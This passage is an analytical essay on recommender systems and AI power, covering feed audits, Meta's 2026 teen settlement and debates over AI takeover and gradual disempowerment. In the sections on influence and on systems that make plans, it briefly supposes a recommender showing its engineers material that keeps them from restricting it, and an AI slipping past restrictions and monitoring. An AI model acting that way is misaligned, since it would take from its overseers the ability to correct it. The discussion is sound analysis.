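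On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched. The gap was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan content, and it didn't change as the accounts watched more videos. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate news. Far-right videos had essentially disappeared from their sidebars within about 30 videos, though they lingered longer on the homepage.

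This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube steadily led viewers to more extreme videos in that period. But an automated account has no tastes to change, and the real people's choices may have reflected years of earlier recommendations. The viewing records begin in October 2021, after YouTube substantially changed its algorithm in 2019, so they can't show whether Russell was right about the systems in use when he wrote his book.

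Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured opinions as well as viewing in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage on a site that resembled YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants chose each new video from a list of four. Some got lists with two videos from each side, and others got lists with three from the side of the video they had just watched.

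The slanted lists changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos watched rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. If people had chosen at random from the slanted lists, the shift would have been about 12 points, so the change may largely reflect which videos were available. Opinions barely changed. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the largest clear one was 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale, among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, people who watched increasingly extreme videos ended up with much the same opinions as people whose videos stayed equally extreme.

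The sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment but short compared with years of using an app. Liu and colleagues can't rule out slow effects or strong effects on a small, susceptible group. Russell's mechanism is supposed to work slowly, so the experiment is a better test of whether slanted recommendations persuade people quickly than of his claim.

Other audits have measured whether feeds favor the left or the right. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 automated accounts in six political groups. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that automated accounts saw a Republican skew. It compared that skew with what likes, views, follower counts and similar measures would predict. A skew in either direction is not good evidence for Russell's mechanism, which would push people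 on the left further left and people on the right further right.

### Influence, selection and resistance to correction

The clearest evidence that recommendations affect people comes from Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. Switching on the algorithmic feed changed both users' political opinions and the accounts they followed.

It is much less certain whether training selected the software *because* it changes people. Training certainly favours items that get people to click or keep watching now. A participant in the forum thread guesses that it would favour extreme political videos even if they never made anyone more predictable, because they attract clicks immediately. The feed would look the same in either case, so finding extreme posts in it can't show why training selected the software.

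A better test would randomly assign users of one platform to a myopic or a long-term recommender for several months, then give both groups the same varied choices. If the long-term group's tastes had moved further, and the extra engagement depended on that movement, that would strongly support Russell's explanation. The simulations show that this result is possible under conditions their designers chose, but none of the field studies described here made the comparison.

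A system that seeks resources or resists correction would be a different case, and neither the simulations nor the field studies provide evidence of one. YouTube's REINFORCE model can only choose videos. It cannot buy computers, copy itself or block an update. In principle, a recommender with a long enough horizon could learn to show voters or its own engineers material that made them less likely to restrict it. To learn that from past data, it would need examples in which such material had led to more engagement. A reward that covers ten hours could not credit a video for a law that failed to pass a year later.

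## Who can change the system, and who gains from it

A recommender can't change its own objective, but the people who run it can do so whenever they like. In 2022 Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed measuring a platform's performative power, which they defined as the extent to which it can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm.

To calculate it, one picks a set of people or searches and an outcome *z*, such as 1 if somebody clicks a certain link and 0 if not. One then compares the outcome under the current algorithm with the outcome under each alternative the company could adopt:

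performative power = largest average of |*z* under current algorithm − *z* under alternative|

Performative power is the average change in behaviour across the whole set, under the alternative that changes behaviour most. Changes in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose a company moves a link down the page, and on 100 searches 25 people stop clicking it while 6 others start. The link loses 19 clicks, but the company has changed what happened on 31 searches. Nobody can observe the same search under both arrangements, so outsiders can measure only the net loss of 19, which gives a minimum for performative power.

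Accuracy is not part of the definition. A company with a mediocre algorithm could have a lot of performative power if its users couldn't easily leave, while a newcomer with an excellent algorithm would have power over only its few users. In the simple market that Hardt and his co-authors modelled, a monopoly had the most performative power. Personalisation increased that power, while competition and outside options reduced it.

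### Rearranging Google's results

In *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured performative power in web search without Google's help. Their browser extension rearranged the search page in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw it, and picked the arrangement at random for each search. Between September 2023 and January 2024, it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, nearly all on Google.

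People clicked the first link on 43 per cent of searches when it stayed in place, but on only 24 per cent when the extension swapped it with the second link. The researchers also hid ads and shopping boxes on some searches to measure how many clicks those features normally take from the links.

| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the link lost |
|---|---|
| First link moved to second place | 44% |
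| First link moved to third place | more than 50% |
| Second link moved to third place | 39% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| First link moved to second place, with ads and boxes added | 66% |

The last two rows cover only searches on which Google would normally show a shopping box, about 3 per cent of the total. These rows resemble the conduct for which the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017. Google had moved rival price-comparison services down its results and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

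The researchers had personally contacted the participants, who may not be typical. But the Commission had found a similar loss in Britain when a link dropped two places. Whichever link came first got the most clicks on average, but Google's judgement of relevance also mattered, because its original first link got more clicks at the top than the second or third link did when moved there.

Google can therefore redirect a large share of a website's visitors by moving the site's link in its search results. Users may not stop using Google in response, at least for a while. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, reversing the order of Bing's results had little measurable effect on how many people kept using Bing.

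### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Mark Zuckerberg has the final say over the ranking at Meta. He owns about 14 per cent of the company's shares, but most of his carry ten votes each. This gives him about 61 per cent of the votes, so he would win even if every other shareholder voted to replace him. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet.

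In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He said the change would be good for people's well-being and expected it to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. *The Wall Street Journal*, which obtained internal documents from the former employee Frances Haugen, reported in 2021 that the company had also been worried that people were commenting and posting less.

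The documents showed that the new weights gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. Posts that drew long arguments in the comments therefore scored very well. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. A party has some reason to blame Facebook for its tone, so the estimate may be biased, but Facebook's staff took the problem seriously enough to propose changes.

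Managers were slow to act on the warnings. In April 2020, according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test removing a boost for posts predicted to be widely reshared, but not to adopt the change if it noticeably reduced meaningful social interactions. *The Washington Post*, using the same set of documents, reported that Facebook's data scientists had confirmed by 2019 that posts that drew angry-face reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face in stages and set it to zero only in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and disturbing material, and their activity on Facebook didn't fall.

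Zuckerberg could change what billions of people saw, but he couldn't ensure that the change had the effect he had announced. He had chosen to reward comments, and the software found posts that would get them. Part of the delay in fixing this was his own choice, because by 2020 he knew about the side effects and still prioritized the measure that caused them.

Mark Zuckerberg has reversed other decisions faster. In February 2024 Instagram stopped recommending political posts from strangers unless users asked for them. In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta began to recommend them again.

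### Musk's posts on X

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The following February, the newsletter Platformer reported that he was furious because his post about the Super Bowl had drawn about 9 million views, while President Biden's had drawn 29 million. About 80 engineers worked on the problem, and by the next afternoon the system was multiplying the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk called the article bogus and blamed a disgruntled employee, but many users had noticed his posts filling their feeds that day.

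A multiplier that large makes the prediction almost irrelevant. The provocative question in the earlier example scored 0.145 under the 2023 weights. If the multiplier applied to the final score, a post by Musk scoring only 0.0002 before the multiplier would have ranked above it.

In a 2024 working paper, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts jumped by 138 per cent from around 13 July that year. This is weaker evidence of interference because a gunman shot at Trump that day and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards, so people had good reason to be more interested in his posts.

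### The transfer of TikTok's US business

Other companies, courts and governments can limit owners' control. Apple cut off much of Meta's data by changing a default, and a judge ordered Google to share some of its search data. The US government went further and forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business. A law passed in April 2024 required ByteDance to sell the business or see the app banned, because Congress feared that China's government could use TikTok to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration negotiated a deal.

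The TikTok sale closed on 22 January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15 per cent of a new joint venture, and other investors hold most of the rest. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the law's 20 per cent limit. The new company controls American users' data and decides which posts break the rules.

The algorithm was harder to transfer because China had added this kind of recommendation technology to its export controls in 2020, so ByteDance needed Beijing's approval. Under the deal, ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the joint venture, which retrains it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. ByteDance no longer runs the American feed, but it still earns money from it because it kept control of TikTok's advertising and online shopping businesses in the United States.

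The 2024 law forbids TikTok's US business to cooperate with ByteDance on running the recommendation algorithm, and some members of Congress questioned whether a licence met that condition. Critics also distrusted the new owners, who include Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of Trump. Within days of the sale, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of the administration, and California's governor announced a review. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. Complaints alone can't settle which explanation was right, because either a technical fault or deliberate suppression could leave a video with no views.

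### The settlement over teenagers

US states have also forced changes on Meta without taking ownership from anyone. On 18 August 2026 a trial began in California over claims that Instagram and Facebook harmed children and encouraged compulsive use. Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the states sued over the apps' design and Meta's statements about them (Fortune, 2026). Meta denied the claims but settled after eight days. Meta says 52 attorneys general from states and territories joined, while the California Attorney General says 51 did.

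Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years under the deal, or about $18 billion with a separate agreement in Texas. The main settlement averages at most $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue, which PBS gives as $201 billion.

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the changes to the apps for users under 18 in the participating states and territories, most of which must last ten years. Teenagers get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram, which they can turn off only with a parent's permission. The apps block them by default from midnight to 6 a.m., mute most notifications during school hours, and hide the number of likes on posts. Private messages are exempt from the time limits.

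Teenagers can also choose a feed without personalised recommendations, and parents can require it, but the personalised feed remains the default. Apple's tracking rule and the search experiment both suggest that many people keep the default, so the time limit will probably affect far more teenagers than the option to switch feeds.

### Doubts about enforcement

TechRadar's *Meta settles its alleged social media harm case for $18B* calls the changes almost impossible to enforce. One difficulty is that Meta has to know who is under 18, and teenagers can enter a false date of birth. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta has a year to build a system that separates children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required accuracy. Meta already tries to spot teenagers who claim to be adults. The limits on Meta's use of prediction will therefore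 depend partly on how well it predicts people's ages.

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents and researchers would then have to trust the attorneys general to notice if the limits aren't working.

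Other critics think the terms would be too weak even if Meta followed them perfectly. Jennifer King of Stanford University points out that the terms leave infinite scroll in place. 5Rights Foundation's *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial* objects that the deal relies on access restrictions and optional features instead of changing engagement-driven design by default. That criticism is largely fair about ranking. The settlement limits teenagers' daily use to two hours, but Meta can still rank posts for engagement during that time for anyone who keeps the default feed.

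Keller (2026) argues in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that the First Amendment would bar many of these rules if legislators imposed them, and that private settlements let states avoid that limit without giving users a chance to object. If courts agreed, they might strike down some of the terms.

### The New Mexico penalty

New Mexico stayed out of the settlement and pursued its own cases. In October 2026 a judge there ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica affair, or about $580 for each of the more than 43 million consumer protection violations a jury had found. The state had asked for $35 billion to $45 billion, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026).

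The penalty is for misleading users about privacy and content moderation, not for how Facebook ranks posts. It equals about an eighth of Meta's 2025 revenue, so it would hurt Meta far more than a year's payment under the settlement. But Meta plans to appeal and may never pay the full amount. The order was reported hours before Meta published its third-quarter results. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's shares then rose by more than 5 per cent in after-hours trading. Investors apparently cared more about Meta's growth than about the penalty, or expected the appeal to succeed.

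### Why the settlement depends on TikTok and YouTube

About $12 billion of the main settlement is guaranteed. Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if its rivals accept similar restrictions on teenagers and make comparable payments. In its statement, Meta names TikTok and YouTube as those rivals and says that half of the conditional money depends on each company's payment. Bansal and Hendrix also include Snap in their description of the settlement document. If the rivals join, Meta must also cut its daily limit to one hour per app and extend its night-time block from six hours to nine, according to Platformer.

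Meta says that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". The experiment in the FTC case supports this, since people paid to use Instagram less turned disproportionately to TikTok and YouTube.

Suppose a teenager spends three hours a day on Instagram and three on TikTok. If only Instagram has a two-hour limit and she moves half of the lost hour to TikTok, she spends two hours on Instagram and three and a half on TikTok. If both apps have the limit, she spends two hours on each. Instagram loses an hour either way, but limiting both apps stops TikTok from gaining an extra half-hour of her time each day, along with the ad revenue and data that come with it. It also cuts her total time on the two apps by two hours instead of half an hour, which is what the states want.

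Platformer calls the arrangement a "game of prisoner's dilemma", in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, even though all would prefer that everyone cooperate. The comparison works only if the companies benefit from shared limits, such as by facing fewer lawsuits, because companies that cared only about viewing time would prefer no limits.

The terms don't prove that Meta badly wants its rivals to join, since it would then have to pay about $5 billion and lose more of its teenage users' time. Meta may think equal restrictions are worth that. It may also have expected the conditions not to be met, in which case it got credit for an offer it didn't expect to have to honor. Either way, the states now have a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. Keller calls the payment a bounty and has found no precedent for it.

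TikTok first responded with a cheaper deal, settling with Alabama in September for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle. Keller considers TikTok's promises to change the app fairly weak compared with Meta's. If other states accepted similar terms, TikTok could end its legal trouble without matching Meta's limits.

A company can give up some engagement even if its rivals don't, but competition makes this expensive. In late 2017 Facebook began showing fewer viral videos, which cut the time people spent on it by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5 per cent. Its revenue still grew by 37 per cent in 2018. But TikTok had hardly arrived in the United States then, so viewers had fewer places to go, and the same change would be riskier now.

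An owner with enough money can also ignore the market for a while. In July 2023 Musk said X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Many advertisers had left because of how he managed the site. He kept control and didn't restore the policies they had preferred. A chief executive who answered to ordinary shareholders might have lost the job.

### Who gets the money

In 2025 Meta spent about $26 billion buying back shares from its shareholders and paid them another $5.3 billion in dividends, roughly $700 million of it to Zuckerberg. A growing part of Meta's income now goes to the suppliers of AI hardware and data centres. The company expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, about 70 per cent of its 2025 revenue.

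Advertisers gain customers, but they have to bid against one another to reach them, so much of the benefit goes to the platform. In the 2021 experiment inside Meta, the median campaign cost about $38 for each extra customer. At that price, a shop that earned $50 from a new customer would keep $12, and one that earned $30 would lose money. Small advertisers paid much less per customer, so they may have gained more per dollar.

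Creators' earnings depend on the platform's terms. YouTube gives creators 55 per cent of the revenue from ads on their ordinary videos. In 2025 it said it had paid creators, artists and media companies more than $100 billion over four years. Facebook said in October 2024 that it had paid creators more than $2 billion over the previous year, while Meta earned $161 billion from advertising in 2024. That comparison excludes direct payments from sponsors, which matter a great deal on Instagram. But most posts on Meta's apps come from people who expect no payment, so the company can fill its feeds without sharing much of the revenue.

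People can gain influence from a recommendation system without making money from it. Political activists gained reach on X when users switched to the algorithmic feed, whether or not they earned anything from their posts. They depend on a ranking that X can change without asking them.

### Political spending

The companies also use their income to influence the people who could restrict them. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025. It then set up political committees to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on this effort, which is a very large sum in state politics but less than Meta takes in every three hours.

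Meta and Google each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration. Trump had sued Meta, Twitter and YouTube for suspending his accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. All three companies settled in 2025. Meta agreed to pay $25 million, X, formerly Twitter, about $10 million, and YouTube $24.5 million. They were probably paying partly for the president's goodwill, since they had strong legal arguments and a judge had already dismissed the case against Twitter. They may also have wanted to avoid further legal costs.

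The spending didn't protect Meta from the states that joined the settlement over teenagers, many of them led by Trump's party. Heavy spending and a huge audience also don't guarantee that a platform's owner can win an election. In April 2025 Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on a race for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, and he campaigned on X and in person for his candidate, who lost by about 10 points.

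## Whether these systems refute the claim that skill brings no power

Musk could not buy that election, but he and Zuckerberg still have far more power than anyone has gained from owning a chess engine. Whether this counts against the optimist argument depends on what the argument claims. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is already far better than people in some domains, such as chess and Go.
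2. Its skill in those domains has not given it real-world power.
3. What is true of skill in those domains can also be true of greater or broader skill.
4. Therefore, greater skill need not give AI real-world power.

Recommender systems fit the first premise if being slightly better than people at each of a great many predictions counts as superhuman. They challenge the second premise, but how seriously depends on whose power is meant.

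| Claim | What would disprove it | Whether recommenders do |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman skill doesn't always bring power | Proof that it always does | No, because chess engines are still an exception |
| Superhuman skill has never brought anyone power | One case in which it did | Yes, if prediction contributed substantially to the power of Google, Meta or ByteDance |
| Superhuman skill has never given a machine power of its own | One machine with its own money, rights or control | No for money and control; people disagree about influence |

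The conclusion that AI need not gain power requires only the first claim, but it offers little reassurance. Smoking need not cause lung cancer either, and it is still dangerous. A reassuring argument would have to show that AI probably won't gain power, and the third premise would then have to support much more.

Recommenders weaken that premise regardless of who holds the power. A chess engine's moves affect only the game, while a click predictor's output determines what billions of people see and which advertiser pays. Much of the difference comes from what people connected the software to. Chess engines may lack power because they are isolated. If so, they are weak evidence about a skilful system with access to money, computers or staff. This objection applies less to Barak and Edelman's version, which relies mainly on doubts about the value of superhuman long-term planning.

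### Recommenders as AI's first hold on society

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in his 2024 book *Nexus* that recommendation algorithms are already more than tools. His main example is Myanmar, where in 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 members of the Rohingya Muslim minority into Bangladesh. People wrote the hateful posts that had spread on Facebook, but Harari points out that software chose which posts to promote and could have promoted cooking lessons or sermons on compassion instead. A printing press makes no such choice, so he puts part of the blame on decisions by a non-human intelligence.

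Harari is right that the software made choices that nobody reviewed individually, but Facebook's managers had set its objective, which was engagement. Facebook also had very few staff who could read Burmese, and Myanmar's army ran a covert propaganda operation on the site. Nobody has separated the effect of the ranking from these other causes.

In a 2023 talk, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. In an article written with Harari the same month, they said humanity had lost. They blame feeds for polarisation and poor mental health, among other harms. Long-term trends in party hostility don't support such a broad claim about polarisation.

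Harris and Raskin explain the cause more convincingly. They think a technology that confers power starts a race that ends badly unless the competitors coordinate. Meta has offered to tighten its limits on teenagers further if TikTok and YouTube accept similar ones, which fits this account. But the race is between companies, and it could happen even if the ranking software were fairly crude.

Some members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, have argued online that feeds could threaten humanity's survival. They rely on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system's goal and its ability can vary independently, so software with a trivial goal, such as getting clicks, could still be extremely capable and dangerous. The thesis implies only that such a system is possible, not that YouTube's recommender is one. Others reply that a general AI could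 do everything a recommender does and much else, so reasons to fear general AI don't automatically apply to recommenders.

A more modest argument is that feeds are a risk factor because they could make disasters harder to manage, for example by drawing billions of people's attention away from a pandemic. They would only need the ability to rank posts to do this.

### Capability and power

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capability is intrinsic to an AI system, while power depends on how people design the environment in which the system operates. Their view implies that Harari credits the software with power that comes from its environment. Facebook's ranking had influence because Facebook put it in charge of the feed, and Facebook could have removed it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can choose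 to keep AI as a tool however capable it becomes.

Scott Alexander and his colleagues dispute this approach in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They respond to a passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor call intelligence poorly defined and say that power is what matters. Alexander's team compares this to a tongue-in-cheek paper "proving" that no machine can be larger than a human, because size is also hard to define. A jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person, and they think a superintelligent AI would be just as plainly smarter. This answers the complaint about definitions well, but it doesn't remove the distinction between capability and power, since a pilot controls where a jet goes however large it is.

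Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, gives another reason to keep the two apart. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. That definition includes power in intelligence, so it can't be used to test whether intelligence leads to power. But intelligence may still be one of several things a ruler needs, along with ambition and allies, even though rulers are seldom the cleverest people.

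The main disagreement is over whether outside limits on AI would hold. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a September 2025 guide to their thesis, published by AI as Normal Technology, that an AI can't remove many of its limits by improving its own design, because they are external to the system. Alexander's team thinks AI companies could use a superintelligent system to overcome outside obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each version helps to build a better one.

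Recommenders are a mild example of outside limits coming under pressure, although the pressure comes from their owners. The laws that restrict Meta are outside its software, but revenue from that software helps fund the company's political spending, which has given it only limited protection so far.

The two camps also disagree about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander's team sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level, since exceptional people keep surpassing the exceptional people before them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never proposed a biological limit, because they count the use of tools, including AI, as part of human ability.

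A feed can influence people by selecting which human persuaders each of them hears, as X's algorithm did when it led users to conservative activists. This doesn't require arguing better than a human, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could be correct even if ranking changes many people's opinions.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described two kinds of failure in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In the first, machine learning makes it easier to achieve things that people can measure, such as a fall in reported crime, than things they want but can't easily measure, such as actual safety. People notice the gap at first and improve their measures. Christiano expects this to become harder as the systems grow more complex and people rely on them more. Eventually, human reasoning would have little effect on where society is going,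 even though no machine had set out to take power.

The history of feeds resembles the early part of this story. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time and later added surveys, while Facebook took years to stop rewarding angry-face reactions. But Christiano and the optimists would both expect people to correct such problems at this stage, so these cases don't show who is right. Christiano's second kind of failure involves systems that seek influence for themselves, and there is no evidence that recommenders do this.

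*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work and cooperation. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP.

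If AI does most of the work, most people lose their wages and with them much of their influence as consumers. A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens, much like some governments that rely on oil revenue. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. People could try to protect themselves through the state, but that would make them more dependent on a government that needs them less. All of this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions correctly.

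Kulveit and colleagues mention recommenders as early signs of the change. Software already makes a small share of economic choices by recommending products, and creators adapt their work to suit ranking algorithms. But feeds have replaced people mainly as editors. Platforms still need people to watch, supply much of the material and buy what advertisers sell.

That dependence gives users limited protection. Employees can strike together, and a firm that needs them has to negotiate. Meta depends on its users as a group, but it loses very little when one person stops using its apps, so it doesn't have to give any one of them much say. The case therefore supports the claim that people can have little influence over a system that serves them, but it doesn't show that replacing their labour is the cause.

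Kulveit and colleagues also expect the eventual loss of influence to be effectively irreversible. Feeds are a poor example of that, because managers have changed the feeds' objectives and governments have restricted their use. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar accounts for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stopped while institutions still needed people's work, the later steps might never happen.

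### The comparison with corporations

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace tests the usual argument for AI catastrophe by substituting "corporation" for "AI system". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should end up controlling the future at humanity's expense. Most people see real problems with corporations but don't expect them to cause human extinction.

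Grace concludes that the original argument is incomplete, not that AI is safe. The argument's supporters have to identify a relevant difference between AI and corporations, and she suggests several possible ones. Corporations consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent, and corporations may be less intelligent or less coherent than advanced AI would be.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects that governments should be a better guide than companies to the risks from the most powerful AI, because the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any corporation. This comparison is less comforting, since governments have fought world wars and built nuclear weapons.

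Google and Meta are useful cases for Grace's test because each combines a corporation with superhuman prediction. Both remain subject to courts, and neither has come close to taking control of society. But the prediction is narrow and people still make the companies' major decisions, so these cases can't show what would happen if AI made those decisions too.

### The model without the platform

If a start-up with no app, no records of users' behaviour and no money owned Meta's best ad model, it would have nobody to show ads to and no new data to keep the model accurate. Criteo and AppLovin come closest to selling prediction without a large audience, but they rely on data and ad space from other companies. This favours Narayanan and Kapoor's account over Harari's, because the same software would have had almost no influence without Facebook's users.

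However, hardly anyone has power in isolation. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can order drinks from overseas. Bob is better off because he can trade with a society that draws on many other people's intelligence. Just as Alice's poverty doesn't show that intelligence is useless, the start-up's failure doesn't show that prediction contributes nothing to Meta.

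Skill can also help to gain the missing assets. Google's better results drew users from established search engines, and TikTok's recommendations helped it build an audience, though both companies also had money from investors. In each case, people decided what to do with the skill. A recommender can't raise money or hire anyone. A general AI might earn money by working, but Grace expects its owners would usually keep the proceeds.

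### Examples chosen for their outcome

People discuss Google, Meta and TikTok because they succeeded. Other organisations made impressive predictions but gained little power from them. The Netflix Prize winners got $1 million for a blend of models that Netflix never used, and Cliqz closed even though it roughly matched Google on popular searches. If only one superhuman skill in fifty made its owners powerful, critics of the optimist argument could still cite that spectacular success, despite the 49 failures that support the optimists.

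Optimists also choose convenient examples when they cite chess and Go, which offer little power to anyone who plays them well. A fairer estimate would start from a list of domains in which AI outperforms people, chosen without regard to whether anyone gained power, and count how often someone did. One good case is enough to show that skill can bring power, but predicting that it usually will requires this kind of count.

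Harari's use of Myanmar has the same weakness, since Facebook operated in many countries where no comparable atrocity followed. Grace's comparison has it too, though less obviously. If a corporation had already destroyed humanity, nobody would be alive to discuss it, so humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### When the owners hold the power

Zuckerberg's control of Meta's algorithm may reassure someone who fears that machines will take over, but it won't reassure someone who fears concentrated power, because the other shareholders can't outvote him. Narayanan shares the fear of concentrated power, and he and Kapoor don't offer human ownership as an answer to it.

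Owners are easier to restrain than an independent machine would be, because courts can fine them and legislators can force them to sell. They also depend on employees, who can object or talk to outsiders, as Facebook's researchers and Frances Haugen did.

If AI did the employees' jobs, an owner would need cooperation from fewer people, and regulators would have fewer witnesses. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about police and soldiers, who can refuse a government's orders. More capable AI could therefore increase an owner's power even if it never acted against the owner's wishes.

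### Systems that make plans

Recommenders are a poor guide to AI with plans of its own, whichever side cites them. They don't resist correction, but that is no reassurance about a system that has reasons to resist. Nor is their owners' power evidence that such a system would achieve its aims.

When Apple's tracking rule cut off much of Meta's data, Meta's managers and engineers looked for substitutes. The ad model could only learn from the remaining data. An AI with long-term goals and enough access might itself look for a way around the restriction.

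Alexander's team compares ordinary cybercriminals with Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. A good password protects people from most criminals, who won't spend much effort on any one target, but not from an intelligence service determined to reach them. The team likewise thinks auditing and monitoring are useful while AI is near human level but would not be enough against a hostile superintelligence. Restrictions on feeds can't test this claim, because the software has never tried to get around them.

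Recommenders are more relevant to Harris and Raskin's race between companies, Christiano's first scenario, and Kulveit and colleagues' theory, because none of these requires AI to have plans. Recommenders provide the least evidence about Barak and Edelman's central claim, that an AI with long-term goals would have no decisive advantage over people using short-term tools. Meta and its competitors are all run by people using such tools, and none has had to compete with a company run by an AI.
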